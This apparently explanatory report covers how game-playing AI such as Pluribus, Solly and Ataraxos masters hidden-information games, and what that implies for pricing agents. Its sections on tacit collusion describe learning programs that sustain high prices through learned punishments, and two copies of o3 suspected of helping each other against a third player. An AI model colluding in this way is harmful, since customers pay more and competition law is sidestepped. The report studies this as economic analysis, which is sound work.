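# Game-playing AI and markets: what superhuman play with hidden information implies for collusion and exploitation

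## What do poker tables and markets have in common, and what counts as collusion or exploitation?

AI took longer to master poker than chess because poker players cannot see each other's cards. In 2019 Pluribus, a program built by Brown and Sandholm, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* notes that economists have long applied the mathematics of such games to auctions and pricing. A bidder likewise does not know what an item is worth to the other bidders, and a shop does not know its competitor's costs.

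Firms have begun to leave such decisions to software. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that generative AI sets part of its domestic fares (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*). Economists and competition authorities worry that pricing programs will learn to keep prices high together without any agreement between the firms that run them. A strong program might also learn a weaker one's habits and profit at its expense. Whether success at poker makes either outcome more likely depends on how closely a market resembles a poker game. Comparing the two requires a few ideas from game theory.

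### The basic terms

In a *hidden-information game*, which computer scientists also call an imperfect-information game, some players know things that others do not. Poker players know only their own cards, and bidders in a sealed auction know only their own valuations. A player's actions can reveal what they know, so a good player has to manage what others can infer from those actions.

*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) illustrates this with a miniature version of poker. Three players each get one card from a four-card deck (jack, queen, king, ace) and may bet a single chip. Suppose one player bets only with the ace or, sometimes, the king. An opponent who holds the king then knows that the bettor has the ace, and folds. Soon opponents call only with the ace, so betting with the king becomes a losing move. The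 bettor does better to sometimes bluff with the jack and sometimes hold back with the ace.

A game is *zero-sum* if all players' winnings and losses add up to zero, as in a private poker game. In a *general-sum* game, the total can vary. For example, two bidders who both keep their bids low can both gain at the expense of the auctioneer, who is not one of the players.

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, and it may include chance, such as bluffing one time in five. A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against what the other players are actually doing. For example, if a rival always bids exactly $100 for an item worth $150 to you, your best response is to bid a little over $100. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the players are in equilibrium when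 each picks the three options with equal probability.

In *self-play*, a program trains against copies of itself. A poker program, for example, fills every seat at the table and gradually shifts toward the bets that would have won more. *Regret* is how much more a player would have earned by taking the same action every time, with that action chosen in hindsight to be the best. If a bidder made $30 over ten auctions, and would have made $45 with the best fixed bid of $50, the bidder's regret is $15.

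### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever the opponent does. Suppose Ann and Ben are both playing equilibrium strategies. Ben's strategy is his best response to Ann's, so switching to any other would earn him the same or less. Ann gains whatever Ben loses, so his switching cannot leave her worse off. If the rules favour neither seat, or the players take turns in each, Ann cannot lose on average. In a game as complicated as poker, she often wins, because most opponents make mistakes that benefit her.

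The argument fails when there is a third player. Ben can then change his strategy so that Ann loses money to Carol while he loses nothing. Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to illustrate another difficulty. Players simultaneously choose points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. In equilibrium they spread out evenly. But a ring has infinitely many even arrangements, so a player who picks a point from one of them cannot tell which arrangement the others have in mind.

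*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes the original version. An island beach has twelve spots, arranged like the hours on a clock. Every night for 100 days, three sellers choose where to put their stands, and customers walk to the nearest one. A seller earns the sum of the distances to the next stand in each direction. If two sellers choose the same spot, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. The three payoffs always add up to 24, so an equal share is 8 and the game works exactly like a zero-sum game.

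Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are in equilibrium, as are stands at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. Suppose Alice aims for the first equilibrium and goes to 12, Bob aims for the second and goes to 1, and Candy aims for the third and goes to 2. Each has played a part in an equilibrium, but Bob is stuck between the other two and earns 2, while Alice and Candy earn 11 each. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

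The same game allows alliances. If Alice and Bob stand on opposite sides of the island, Candy earns 6 wherever she goes, and Alice and Bob share the remaining 18. Zinkevich and colleagues ran two tournaments in which programs from different universities and companies played without being able to communicate. Two programs stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first tournament and 96.7% in the second, compared with about 23% if everyone had chosen at random. Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues later built a program to find such partners, described in *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012). It tracks which opponents stay put and which move to suit another player, and uses this to pick an ally. It won a rerun of the first tournament with 8.58 a round, just ahead of the original winner's 8.46.

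Even when the total payoff is fixed, two players can gain by cooperating against a third. Munoz de Cote and colleagues call this alliance tacit collusion. It is easy to sustain because neither ally is tempted to break it. As long as Bob stays opposite Alice, no other spot would earn her more. Collusion is harder for sellers who keep prices high together, since each could earn more today by undercutting the others.

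Ganzfried and colleagues give a simple reason why three-player zero-sum games are so difficult. Any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a player who makes no decisions and pays out whatever the other two win. The original two players keep all their opportunities to cooperate. Two sellers and their customers are a rough real-world example, although customers usually lose more from high prices than the sellers gain.

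Equilibrium strategies can still play well at a full table. Ganzfried and colleagues entered one in their miniature poker game against ten programs from a student project, some of which tried to model their opponents, and it won more than any of them. This was one small game against student programs, but the result is consistent with the later success of Pluribus, whose makers also had no guarantee and judged it by whether it beat people.

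### Exploitation

*Exploitation* means using another agent's predictable mistakes to earn more than equilibrium play would. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. Against someone who always plays Rock, it breaks even on average, while Paper wins every round. *Exploitability* is how much a best response could win from a given fixed strategy. If a win is worth one point, always playing Rock has an exploitability of one point per round, compared with zero for the equilibrium strategy.

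Exploiting an opponent is risky. A player who switches to Paper every time will lose to anyone who notices and switches to Scissors. Brown and Sandholm say that, outside small games, the known methods for learning an opponent's habits need too many hands to compete with people. Pluribus instead plays the same way against everyone.

Two players can also gain at a third's expense in the Lemonade Stand Game. If Candy stands at 2 o'clock every day, Alice and Bob can move to 1 and 3. Candy then earns 2 and they share 22, more than the 18 they would get by standing opposite each other. The tournament programs rarely did this. Some player fell below 6 in only 14.8% of rounds in the first competition and 1.6% in the second, compared with about 42% under random play. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that the gain may not have been worth pursuing, because it meant giving up a stable partnership.

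Someone can be exploited only if they are making a mistake and would play differently if they understood it, but collusion can harm people who are making no mistake. If four shops charge the same high price, a customer can do little except buy less.

### Collusion, cartels and prices that nobody enforces

When firms compete, each one's price is a best response to the others' prices. They would all earn more if they all charged more, but any firm that raised its price alone would lose customers. In *tacit collusion*, competitors keep prices high, or bids low, without an agreement, because each expects the others to react if it competes harder. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, gives two conditions for this to work. The reaction must cost a cheating firm more than it gained by cheating, and the other firms must find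 it in their own interest to react. This report uses *enforcement* for a reaction that makes cheating unprofitable.

An explicit cartel also has an agreement. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. This was plainly illegal. Tacit collusion is usually legal because US and EU law prohibits agreements, and courts look for evidence that the firms communicated.

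High prices can also exist with no collusion of either kind. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that persuade a government to impose a minimum price. He defines collusion by the scheme of reward and punishment behind a price, and treats the price itself as a result. A more common possibility with software is that a program charges too much because it never learned that a lower price would earn more. On a price chart, this looks just like collusion. The way to tell them apart is to make one seller cut its price and see how the others respond.

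Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, applied a test of this kind to pairs of learning programs in a simulated market. In 36% of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Where no such punishments supported high prices, a seller could gain from a price cut, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. A high price may therefore last a good while without enforcement, because sellers gain so little by cutting it.

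Keppo and colleagues argue that the distinction should not matter to regulators, because consumers suffer from a high price whatever process produced it. They measure collusion by whether prices are stable and above the competitive level. That is reasonable for assessing harm to customers, but the mechanism matters a great deal for predicting what more skilful agents will do. An agent that is better at finding best responses will leave a high price alone if rivals would retaliate against a cut. If they would not, it will find the profitable cut that a weaker program missed, and prices will fall.

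### How much patience does it take to deter a price cut?

The threat of lower future profits works only on a seller that values future profits. Economists measure how much it values them with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit next period. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tests language models in a market with four sellers that is simple enough to work through by hand. Each seller has a cost of 1 per unit and offers its own variety of a product. Customers care about price but also have favourites, so a seller that cuts its price wins many of its rivals' customers without taking them all. Some customers buy nothing. For prices p₁ to p₄, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

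e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [1 + the sum of e^((2 − p)/0.25) over all four sellers],

and its profit is that share times (p₁ − 1).

If all four sellers compete, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns 0.0815 per period. If they price like a single monopolist, the price is 2.05 and each earns 0.2011. Their combined profit rises from about 0.33 to 0.80, so the game is general-sum for the sellers. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7% to 23.7%.

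Now let one seller cheat while the others stay at 2.05. By the demand formula its best price is about 1.61. Its share of customers jumps from 19% to 59%, it earns about 0.355 for that period, and its rivals drop to about 0.10 each. Suppose they answer by charging the competitive price forever, a threat that economists call a grim trigger. The seller compares two streams of profit:

- Keep the high price: 0.2011 every period, worth 0.2011/(1 − δ) in total.
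- Cheat: 0.355 once and 0.0815 every period after that, worth 0.355 + δ × 0.0815/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ), the high price is at least as good when

0.2011 ≥ (1 − δ) × 0.355 + δ × 0.0815,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.2011)/(0.355 − 0.0815) ≈ 0.56.

The required patience is the extra profit from cheating divided by the gap between the cheating profit and the competitive profit. The threat deters any seller that values a dollar next period at 56 cents or more today. This takes very little patience, since it corresponds to an interest rate of about 78% per period, and a period in online retail may be a day or an hour. Without any discounting, a cheater gains 0.154 once, then loses 0.12 every period, and is behind by the second period of punishment.

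The required δ is higher when products are identical, because a tiny price cut then captures the whole market. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n firms, or 0.75 for four. The threshold also rises when rivals respond slowly, because a cheating seller earns the extra profit for longer. In Lee's market, it would be about 0.94 if rivals needed ten periods to notice and respond. All four sellers have to meet the threshold, so one impatient firm can make collusion fail.

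The calculation doesn't show whether collusion will happen. Charging 1.33 forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and so are many prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which equilibrium an industry will end up in. Like the players on Lemonade Island, the sellers need to arrive at the same equilibrium without discussing it. For real firms this is probably a larger obstacle than impatience, since almost all of them are patient enough.

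Researchers often report results on a *collusion index*, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a joint monopoly. In Lee's market, an average profit of 0.141 per seller would score about 0.5. The index measures the sellers' profits but not whether they enforce high prices, so a high score can come from collusion or from programs that have not learned to compete.

### Where a market differs from a card table

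Poker tables and markets both involve hidden information and opponents who adapt. The differences below determine how much we can learn about pricing or bidding from a poker result.

| | Six-player poker | Markets and auctions | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the total payoff fixed? | Yes, apart from any fee to the house | No; in Lee's market the sellers' total more than doubles at the monopoly price | With a fixed total, allies can gain only from someone else at the table |
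| Does play repeat against known rivals? | For many hands, but Pluribus treats all opponents alike | Often, among the same few firms; less so in rare, large auctions | Retaliation needs a next round and a known culprit |
| Can victims respond or leave? | Yes; they can change their play or leave the table | Partly; customers can buy less or go elsewhere, and new sellers may enter | High prices last longer where buyers have few alternatives |
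| Do rules forbid signalling? | Yes; players may not share cards or play as a team | The law forbids agreements and swaps of confidential data, but firms may watch public prices and react | A public price can itself serve as a signal |
| Do players know the payoffs? | Yes; the rules settle what each hand pays | Rarely; firms must estimate demand and guess at rivals' costs | Self-play needs a simulation that pays out as the real game does |

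## How do AI systems beat people at multiplayer hidden-information games?

Pluribus learned poker by playing against copies of itself, without any records of human games. The training took eight days on a single server, and Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting the computing power would have cost about $144. Training produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which they call the blueprint. During a match, Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first round of betting and searches for a better strategy in later rounds.

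In hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then appear face up in stages of three, one and one. Players bet before the first stage and after each stage, which makes four rounds. On their turn they can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise (bet more). The best five-card hand among the remaining players wins the pot. Pluribus and its opponents started every hand with $10,000 in chips, and two players had to make opening bets of $50 and $100, the small and big blinds. Researchers usually report winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, each worth 10 cents at these stakes.

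### Making the game smaller

Pluribus groups similar situations together, a technique called *abstraction*, because a strategy that treated every situation separately would not fit in a computer's memory. A player can bet any whole number of dollars from $100 to $10,000, and by the last round there are about 2.4 billion meaningfully different combinations of private and shared cards.

Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 raise sizes at each decision. This loses little, because a bet of $201 works much like a bet of $200. It also sorts card combinations into groups and plays all those in a group identically. A ten-high straight and a nine-high straight might share a group. The first round has only 169 kinds of starting hand and needs no grouping. For each later round, the blueprint has 200 groups (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).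 On the second round, a group contains 6,434 combinations on average, so the blueprint ignores many small differences between hands.

### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned its blueprint by *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR). For every action in every situation, the program keeps a running total of regret, meaning how much better that action would have done than the strategy it was using. It then chooses actions with high regret more often.

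Pluribus uses a Monte Carlo version, which learns from randomly sampled hands instead of working through every possible one. The program picks one of the six seats and plays out a hand, using its current strategy for everyone. Then it returns to each decision that the chosen seat made and plays out the alternatives, including any later decisions they lead to. Because the program controls every seat, it can work out how opponents would have responded to a different bet, which a human player can't do.

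After each hand, the algorithm subtracts the average payoff of its current strategy from each action's payoff and adds the result to that action's regret. It then sets each action's probability in proportion to its regret, giving zero to actions with negative regret. If no action has positive regret, it makes all actions equally likely.

Here is an invented example, in which a player with a middling hand faces a bet:

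| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in hand 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Payoff in hand 1 | $0 | $60 | −$30 |
| Regret after hand 1 | −10 | 50 | −40 |
| Probability in hand 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Payoff in hand 2 | $0 | −$100 | $80 |
| Regret after hand 2 | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Probability in hand 3 | 32% | 18% | 50% |

In hand 1, the payoffs for folding, calling and raising average $10. Calling pays $50 more than that average and the other two actions pay less, so the player always calls in hand 2. This time the opponent has better cards but would have folded to a raise. Calling loses $100, while folding would have been $100 better and raising $180 better. After two hands, the player mixes all three actions and raises half the time.

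Luck dominates the results at first but averages out over many hands. Bluffing emerges without anyone programming it. If the other seats fold too readily, raising with weak cards would have done better, so the regret for not raising grows and such raises become more common. Calling then becomes better than folding for the other seats, so they call more.

The first practice hands are misleading because everyone is playing at random. Pluribus therefore gives later hands more weight during the first 400 minutes of training. It also saves time by skipping actions with extremely negative regret in 95% of its practice rounds. Brown and Sandholm suspect that the first change sped up learning about threefold and the second about twofold.

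In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all the strategies that CFR tries approaches a Nash equilibrium. With six players, CFR is guaranteed only to do as well on average, in the long run, as the best single fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. It also learns to avoid any action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. Neither property ensures that the final strategy won't lose to five unfamiliar opponents, so Brown and Sandholm had to test it against people.

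### Looking ahead when cards are hidden

During play, the program searches for a more detailed strategy for the current situation, without grouping cards in the current round. Searching to the end of the hand would take too long with several players left, so early in a hand the search has to stop partway and estimate what each position is worth.

Chess programs have for decades chosen moves by looking ahead and scoring the resulting positions, but this method breaks down when players hide information. Suppose Ann secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors, and then Ben chooses. Ann's program looks one move ahead and assumes that Ben will pick each option a third of the time, as in equilibrium. All three of Ann's options then appear to be worth zero, so the program could play Rock every time. Ben would soon notice and switch to Paper. A single number can't represent the value of Rock, because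 that value depends on how often Ann plays it.

Pluribus deals with this by letting players change their strategy at the point where the search stops. Each player still in the hand, including Pluribus, can choose among four ways of playing the rest:

- follow the blueprint;
- follow it but fold more;
- follow it but call more;
- follow it but raise more.

The program creates the version that folds more by multiplying every probability of folding by five and rescaling. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, this version folds 56%, calls 28% and raises 17%. The search now rates a lopsided plan poorly because some opponent can pick the continuation that punishes it. In an earlier two-player version of the method, only the opponent could choose a continuation, which made the program too cautious. Brown and Sandholm credit the limited search with making six-player poker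 feasible, and estimate that it cut the computing power and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000.

Pluribus also has to bluff often enough to avoid giving away its cards. There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, and Pluribus tracks how likely each player, including itself, would seem to hold each pair to an onlooker who saw only the betting. Before acting, it works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, balancing strong hands and bluffs so that a bet reveals little. It then makes the move for the hand it actually has.

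Pluribus estimates its opponents' cards by assuming that they bet as it would in their place. This assumption is often wrong, and Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that a search based on it has no theoretical guarantee, even with two players. The assumption also makes Pluribus respond the same way to a champion and a beginner who have made the same bets.

### The test against professionals

Brown and Sandholm recruited thirteen professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They played five at a time against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The players shared $50,000 according to their results. They used fixed aliases and knew which player was the computer, so they could study how it played. The researchers asked them not to collude.

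Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or $4.80, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's usual winnings at around 50 thousandths, but most of a professional's opponents are weaker than those Pluribus faced. Pluribus's figure is already corrected for some of the luck, for example by taking into account how it would have done with other hands it might have held. Such corrections reduce the variance about ninefold, so 10,000 hands are as informative as about 90,000 would be without them.

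If Pluribus had only been good enough to break even, it would have done at least this well 2.8% of the time (p = 0.028). That figure counts only wins, and a test that also counted equally large losses would give about 5.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence from this match alone is therefore good but not overwhelming. A second experiment, with one professional playing against five copies of Pluribus, also favoured the program.

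Pluribus plays a fixed strategy, so the professionals could have kept exploiting any flaw they found for the rest of the 12 days. Pluribus's winnings held fairly steady, which suggests that they found none they could use.

### Liar's Poker, where everyone keeps bidding

Most hold'em players fold early, so a six-player hand usually turns into a contest between two. Pluribus therefore had less practice against several opponents at once than its six-player format suggests. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) chose Liar's Poker, a game in which nobody can drop out. It was a favourite of Wall Street traders in the 1980s, who played it with the serial numbers on dollar bills.

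In the reduced three-player version, each player has three hidden digits, each 1, 2 or 3. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears among all nine. A player with two 2s can expect two more among the other six digits, and might bid "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or make one higher bid. At the end, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each of them one unit if it was wrong.

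Dewey and colleagues compare Liar's Poker with auctions for radio spectrum, electricity and government bonds. In both settings, people bid with partial information and reveal some of it by bidding. An important difference is that Liar's Poker has no seller at whose expense all the bidders could gain.

Their program, Solly, uses a small neural network instead of CFR. The three-player game has about 10¹⁷ possible states, and CFR scales badly in games with long sequences of bids. In an earlier project on a similar dice game, a single round of training took about four and a half days for one pair of dice rolls. A neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Solly's network trained by self-play with *regularised Nash dynamics* (R-NaD), which DeepMind had used for the board game Stratego.

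R-NaD is designed to stop self-play from going round in circles, as it often does. Suppose two programs learn rock-paper-scissors together, and one happens to favour Rock. The other shifts toward Paper, the first responds by shifting toward Scissors, and the chase may never end. R-NaD gives each player a reference strategy and a penalty for straying from it. The penalty slows the chase until it settles at a compromise between winning and staying close to the reference. That compromise becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In two-player zero-sum games, the successive compromises approach a Nash equilibrium. This isn't guaranteed with three players, but Dewey and colleagues used the method anyway and judged it by the results.

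Solly's opponents were former traders and fund managers with decades of experience at the game. In 100 three-player hands against two of them at a time, Solly won an average of 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15. A player only as good as the humans would have an average at least this far from zero, in either direction, 27% of the time (p = 0.27). Solly's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. In two-player games, it won 48 of 100 hands in the same reduced format and 55 of 100 in a larger one.

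These results show that Solly played about as well as the experts. The statistics don't support Dewey and colleagues' claim that it was the first AI to defeat elite players at the reduced game, since an edge of 0.17 would need about 300 hands to be statistically significant. Matching experts is still impressive for a small network that doesn't search during play. Solly also found a style that the experts had not. It made a second bid after a challenge in about a third of three-player hands, often as a bluff, compared with 8% for each human.

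### Stratego and dou dizhu

Pluribus can track every hand an opponent might hold because there are only 1,326. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's flag. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues describe Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human Stratego players.

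Ataraxos also learns by self-play with a penalty that keeps the learning stable. The penalty and the size of each learning step start large and shrink together, so the program improves quickly at first and makes finer adjustments later. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate plausible arrangements of those pieces, then plays out its candidate moves from these arrangements, up to 40 moves ahead. It then shifts its strategy by a limited amount toward the moves that did best.

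When Sokota and colleagues removed that limit, Ataraxos played much worse than it did with no search at all. The search had simulated the opponent with Ataraxos's own network, so it tuned its moves to that network's quirks, and those moves could be poor against opponents that did not share them.

Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew the program would not adapt. Visitors to the 2025 world championship played another 40 games against it and won 2. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepMind's earlier program, which never reached the level of the top players.

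Stratego has only two players, but Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, competes against two peasants. The peasants share a goal but can't see each other's cards. Ataraxos beat the best previous programs over 10,000 deals, each played twice with the roles swapped, but it did not play against people. The same program always played both peasants, so the games didn't test how well Ataraxos would cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

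### Where language models stand

The programs above each learned one game at a time. Large language models can play from a written description of the hand, and firms are more likely to use them as general-purpose agents. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues at the poker-training company GTO Wizard tested language models at two-player no-limit hold'em against the company's own program, which plays close to equilibrium. Each model played 5,000 hands with no outside tools.

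Every model lost, but the losses have shrunk quickly. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later tested newer models against the same opponent. The table shows both sets of results in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard's program |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |
| A program that folds whenever it can't check | −646 |
| Grok 4 | −600 |
| Slumbot, winner of the 2018 computer poker championship | −194 |
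| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with expert guidance | −87 |
| GPT-5.5 with expert guidance | −57 |

At poker, GPT-4 lost twice as fast as a player who folds to every bet. Less than three years later, GPT-5.3 lost about an eighth as fast as GPT-4 and did about as well as Slumbot, a specialised poker program. The newest of these scores are from May 2026, so current models are probably better still.

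Some of the remaining losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of its hands. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a four, with two more on the table, and described its hand as a worthless king and queen. A deeper problem is that the models choose the best action for the hand they hold, without accounting for how they would play their other possible hands. When GPT-5.3 reraised before the shared cards appeared, it almost always had one of the best hands, so an alert opponent could fold. Pluribus avoids this by balancing its play over all 1,326 possible hands.

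Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) also found, in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, that models' actions often departed from the models' own reasoning. Outside help reduces both problems. Li and colleagues wrote a library of expert advice covering about 60 betting patterns. A simple program selects advice that fits the current situation, adds it to the prompt and rules out unreasonable actions. This roughly halved the models' losses. When Lin and colleagues let a model consult a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play, the model played better than the other language-model agents they tested. A firm's language-model agent could use specialised tools in the same way, so its score without them understates what it might do.

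In the largest test, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models current in February 2026 played 900,000 hands of two-player hold'em against each other. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 466 thousandths of a big blind per hand, followed by o3 with 297 and Grok 4 with 271. GPT-5.2 won at almost ten times Pluribus's rate, but against far weaker opponents.

Grok 4's third place in Game Arena is surprising, because against GTO Wizard's program it did little better than it would have by folding every hand. It had a winning record against only three of its nine Game Arena rivals, but it won very large amounts from the weak ones and beat GPT-5 mini, the weakest, in 90% of their matches. Different prompts and stack sizes in the two tests may explain part of the gap, but an agent can evidently win a lot from weak players while losing heavily to a strong one.

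There is less evidence from larger tables. GPT-5.2 also got the highest rating on Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a benchmark where 17 models played 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. In *Poker Arena* (2026), which compared seven models over 50 tournaments, Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips. Memory of earlier sessions helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude, so a longer history does not always make a model better at reading its rivals. None of these benchmarks included human players, so they don't show how close language models are to professionals.

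### What the systems learned to do, and what nobody tested

Pluribus learned to win as many chips as possible in a single hand. Every hand starts with the same stacks, and nothing in its training connects one hand to the next, so it can't go easy on a rival in the hope of a later favour or punish a rival for an earlier hand. Tacit collusion between sellers depends on that kind of link between periods. Solly also treats each round as a separate game. Their success shows that self-play can teach bluffing and careful bidding, but neither system had the opportunity to learn retaliation across rounds.

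All of these games also have a fixed total payoff, except a cooperative card game that Sokota and colleagues used as a further test. The rules leave little room for alliances. Players in two-player poker have nobody to ally with, and the professionals who faced Pluribus had agreed not to collude. In dou dizhu, the rules decide who is on which side. When Google DeepMind added poker to Game Arena, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the challenge "isn't about building alliances". By contrast, an agent in a market may have to work out for itself whether a competitor is worth cooperating with.

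The tests provide little evidence about exploitation either. Pluribus, Solly and Ataraxos all used fixed strategies against experts, so their results don't show how much they could have earned by adapting to a weak opponent. Game Arena comes closer to testing this, because its models could see up to 100 past hands, including opponents' folded cards, and their instructions allowed them to exploit bad habits. But the scores don't separate what a model gained by adapting from what it gained by playing well in general.

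Finally, the specialised programs practised on an exact copy of the real game. Ataraxos played 163 million games of Stratego against itself under the same rules as its match against Niemeijer. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for other problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. A shop that wants to train a pricing agent this way would first have to model how its customers and competitors respond to prices, and the agent would learn to do well against that model, even where the model was wrong.

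## Do AI players at the same table help each other, and how much could a team gain?

If several firms buy the same software, copies of one program may compete with each other. Brown and Sandholm ran an early test of this in poker by seating five copies of Pluribus with one professional, in addition to seating one copy with five professionals. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who had each won more than $7 million at live poker, each played 5,000 hands against five copies. Both received $2,000 for playing, and whoever did better against the program earned another $2,000.

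The two men lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. If they had been exactly as good as Pluribus, they would have done this badly only 1.4% of the time. Elias lost 40 thousandths per hand and Ferguson 25, a difference that luck could easily explain.

The researchers replayed every hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's, according to their supplementary materials. Six identical players must break even on average, so the subtraction removes some of the luck of the cards without favouring either side.

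### What five copies can do without colluding

Brown and Sandholm point out that the copies of Pluribus could not intentionally collude, because the program does not know who its opponents are and does not adapt to them. A copy therefore could not choose to go easy on another copy.

This leaves room for unintended effects. Pluribus interprets every opponent's bets as if that opponent used its own strategy. This is accurate only for a copy, so the five copies could infer each other's hands better than they could infer Elias's or Ferguson's. Pluribus had also trained at a table full of copies, much like the one in this match. However, the human faced five opponents with the same strategy, so anything he learned about one applied to all five.

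Comparing the two Pluribus matches gives a rough idea of how much these effects mattered. If Pluribus has a certain edge over each human at the table, and these edges add up, one copy among five humans should win about as much per hand as one human loses among five copies. If the copies helped each other, the lone human should lose more than that.

The lone copy won 48 thousandths per hand and the lone humans lost 32, so there is no sign of an extra loss from copies helping each other. But the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 29, so the data are still compatible with an extra loss of 40 thousandths, more than the humans lost in total. The two matches also involved different people. If the copies did help each other, these results could easily have failed to show it.

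### Solly against two copies of o3

Dewey and colleagues suspect "a subtle form of collusion" between two copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They seated both copies with Solly, their Liar's Poker program. Per 100 rounds, one copy won 15 units, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3.

Their explanation is that o3 bids honestly and treats other players' bids as honest. It works out which bid is most likely to succeed given its own digits, and it rarely considers bluffing. When one copy bids on 2s, it probably holds some, so its twin can usually rely on that bid. The copy with the advantage acted just after its twin and just before Solly, so it could combine the twin's information with its own digits before Solly could bid.

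Collusion is a misleading word for these results because the winning copy gained mainly at its twin's expense, and a cartel that worked that way would not last long. The winning copy gained 15 units per 100 rounds, while its twin lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Together, the two copies gained only the 3 units that Solly lost.

The honest bids were also public. Solly could have used them, but it plays a fixed strategy learned against copies of itself, which bluff often. Dewey and colleagues expect human players would soon notice the pattern and beat both copies easily.

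The evidence is also limited. Dewey and colleagues call the test preliminary and don't give an exact number of rounds. They played few because o3 sometimes took a minute to make one bid. If luck mattered as much as in Solly's match against humans, they would need about 400 rounds to show that the winning copy's gain of 15 units wasn't just luck, and about 10,000 to show the same for Solly's loss of 3.

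Another result makes the explanation more plausible. In 1,000 two-player hands, Solly beat a single copy of o3 by 9 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3. Its failure to beat two copies is therefore a little surprising, although the three-player game rewards different skills. Newer models may leak information in a similar way, as GPT-5.3 did with its reraises at poker.

### Helping another player at no cost

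A player can unintentionally help another when two actions are equally good for the player choosing between them but not for everyone else. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a clear case in Kuhn poker, the miniature game with a jack, queen, king and ace. Each player starts by putting one chip in the pot. Players then take turns checking (betting nothing) or betting one more chip. Once someone has bet, the others can only call or fold.

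The game has only 601 positions, including the endings, but its equilibria are hard to find. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still uses it as a test case. Szafron and colleagues found an infinite family of equilibria by studying the strategies that a version of CFR had learned, then proved the result.

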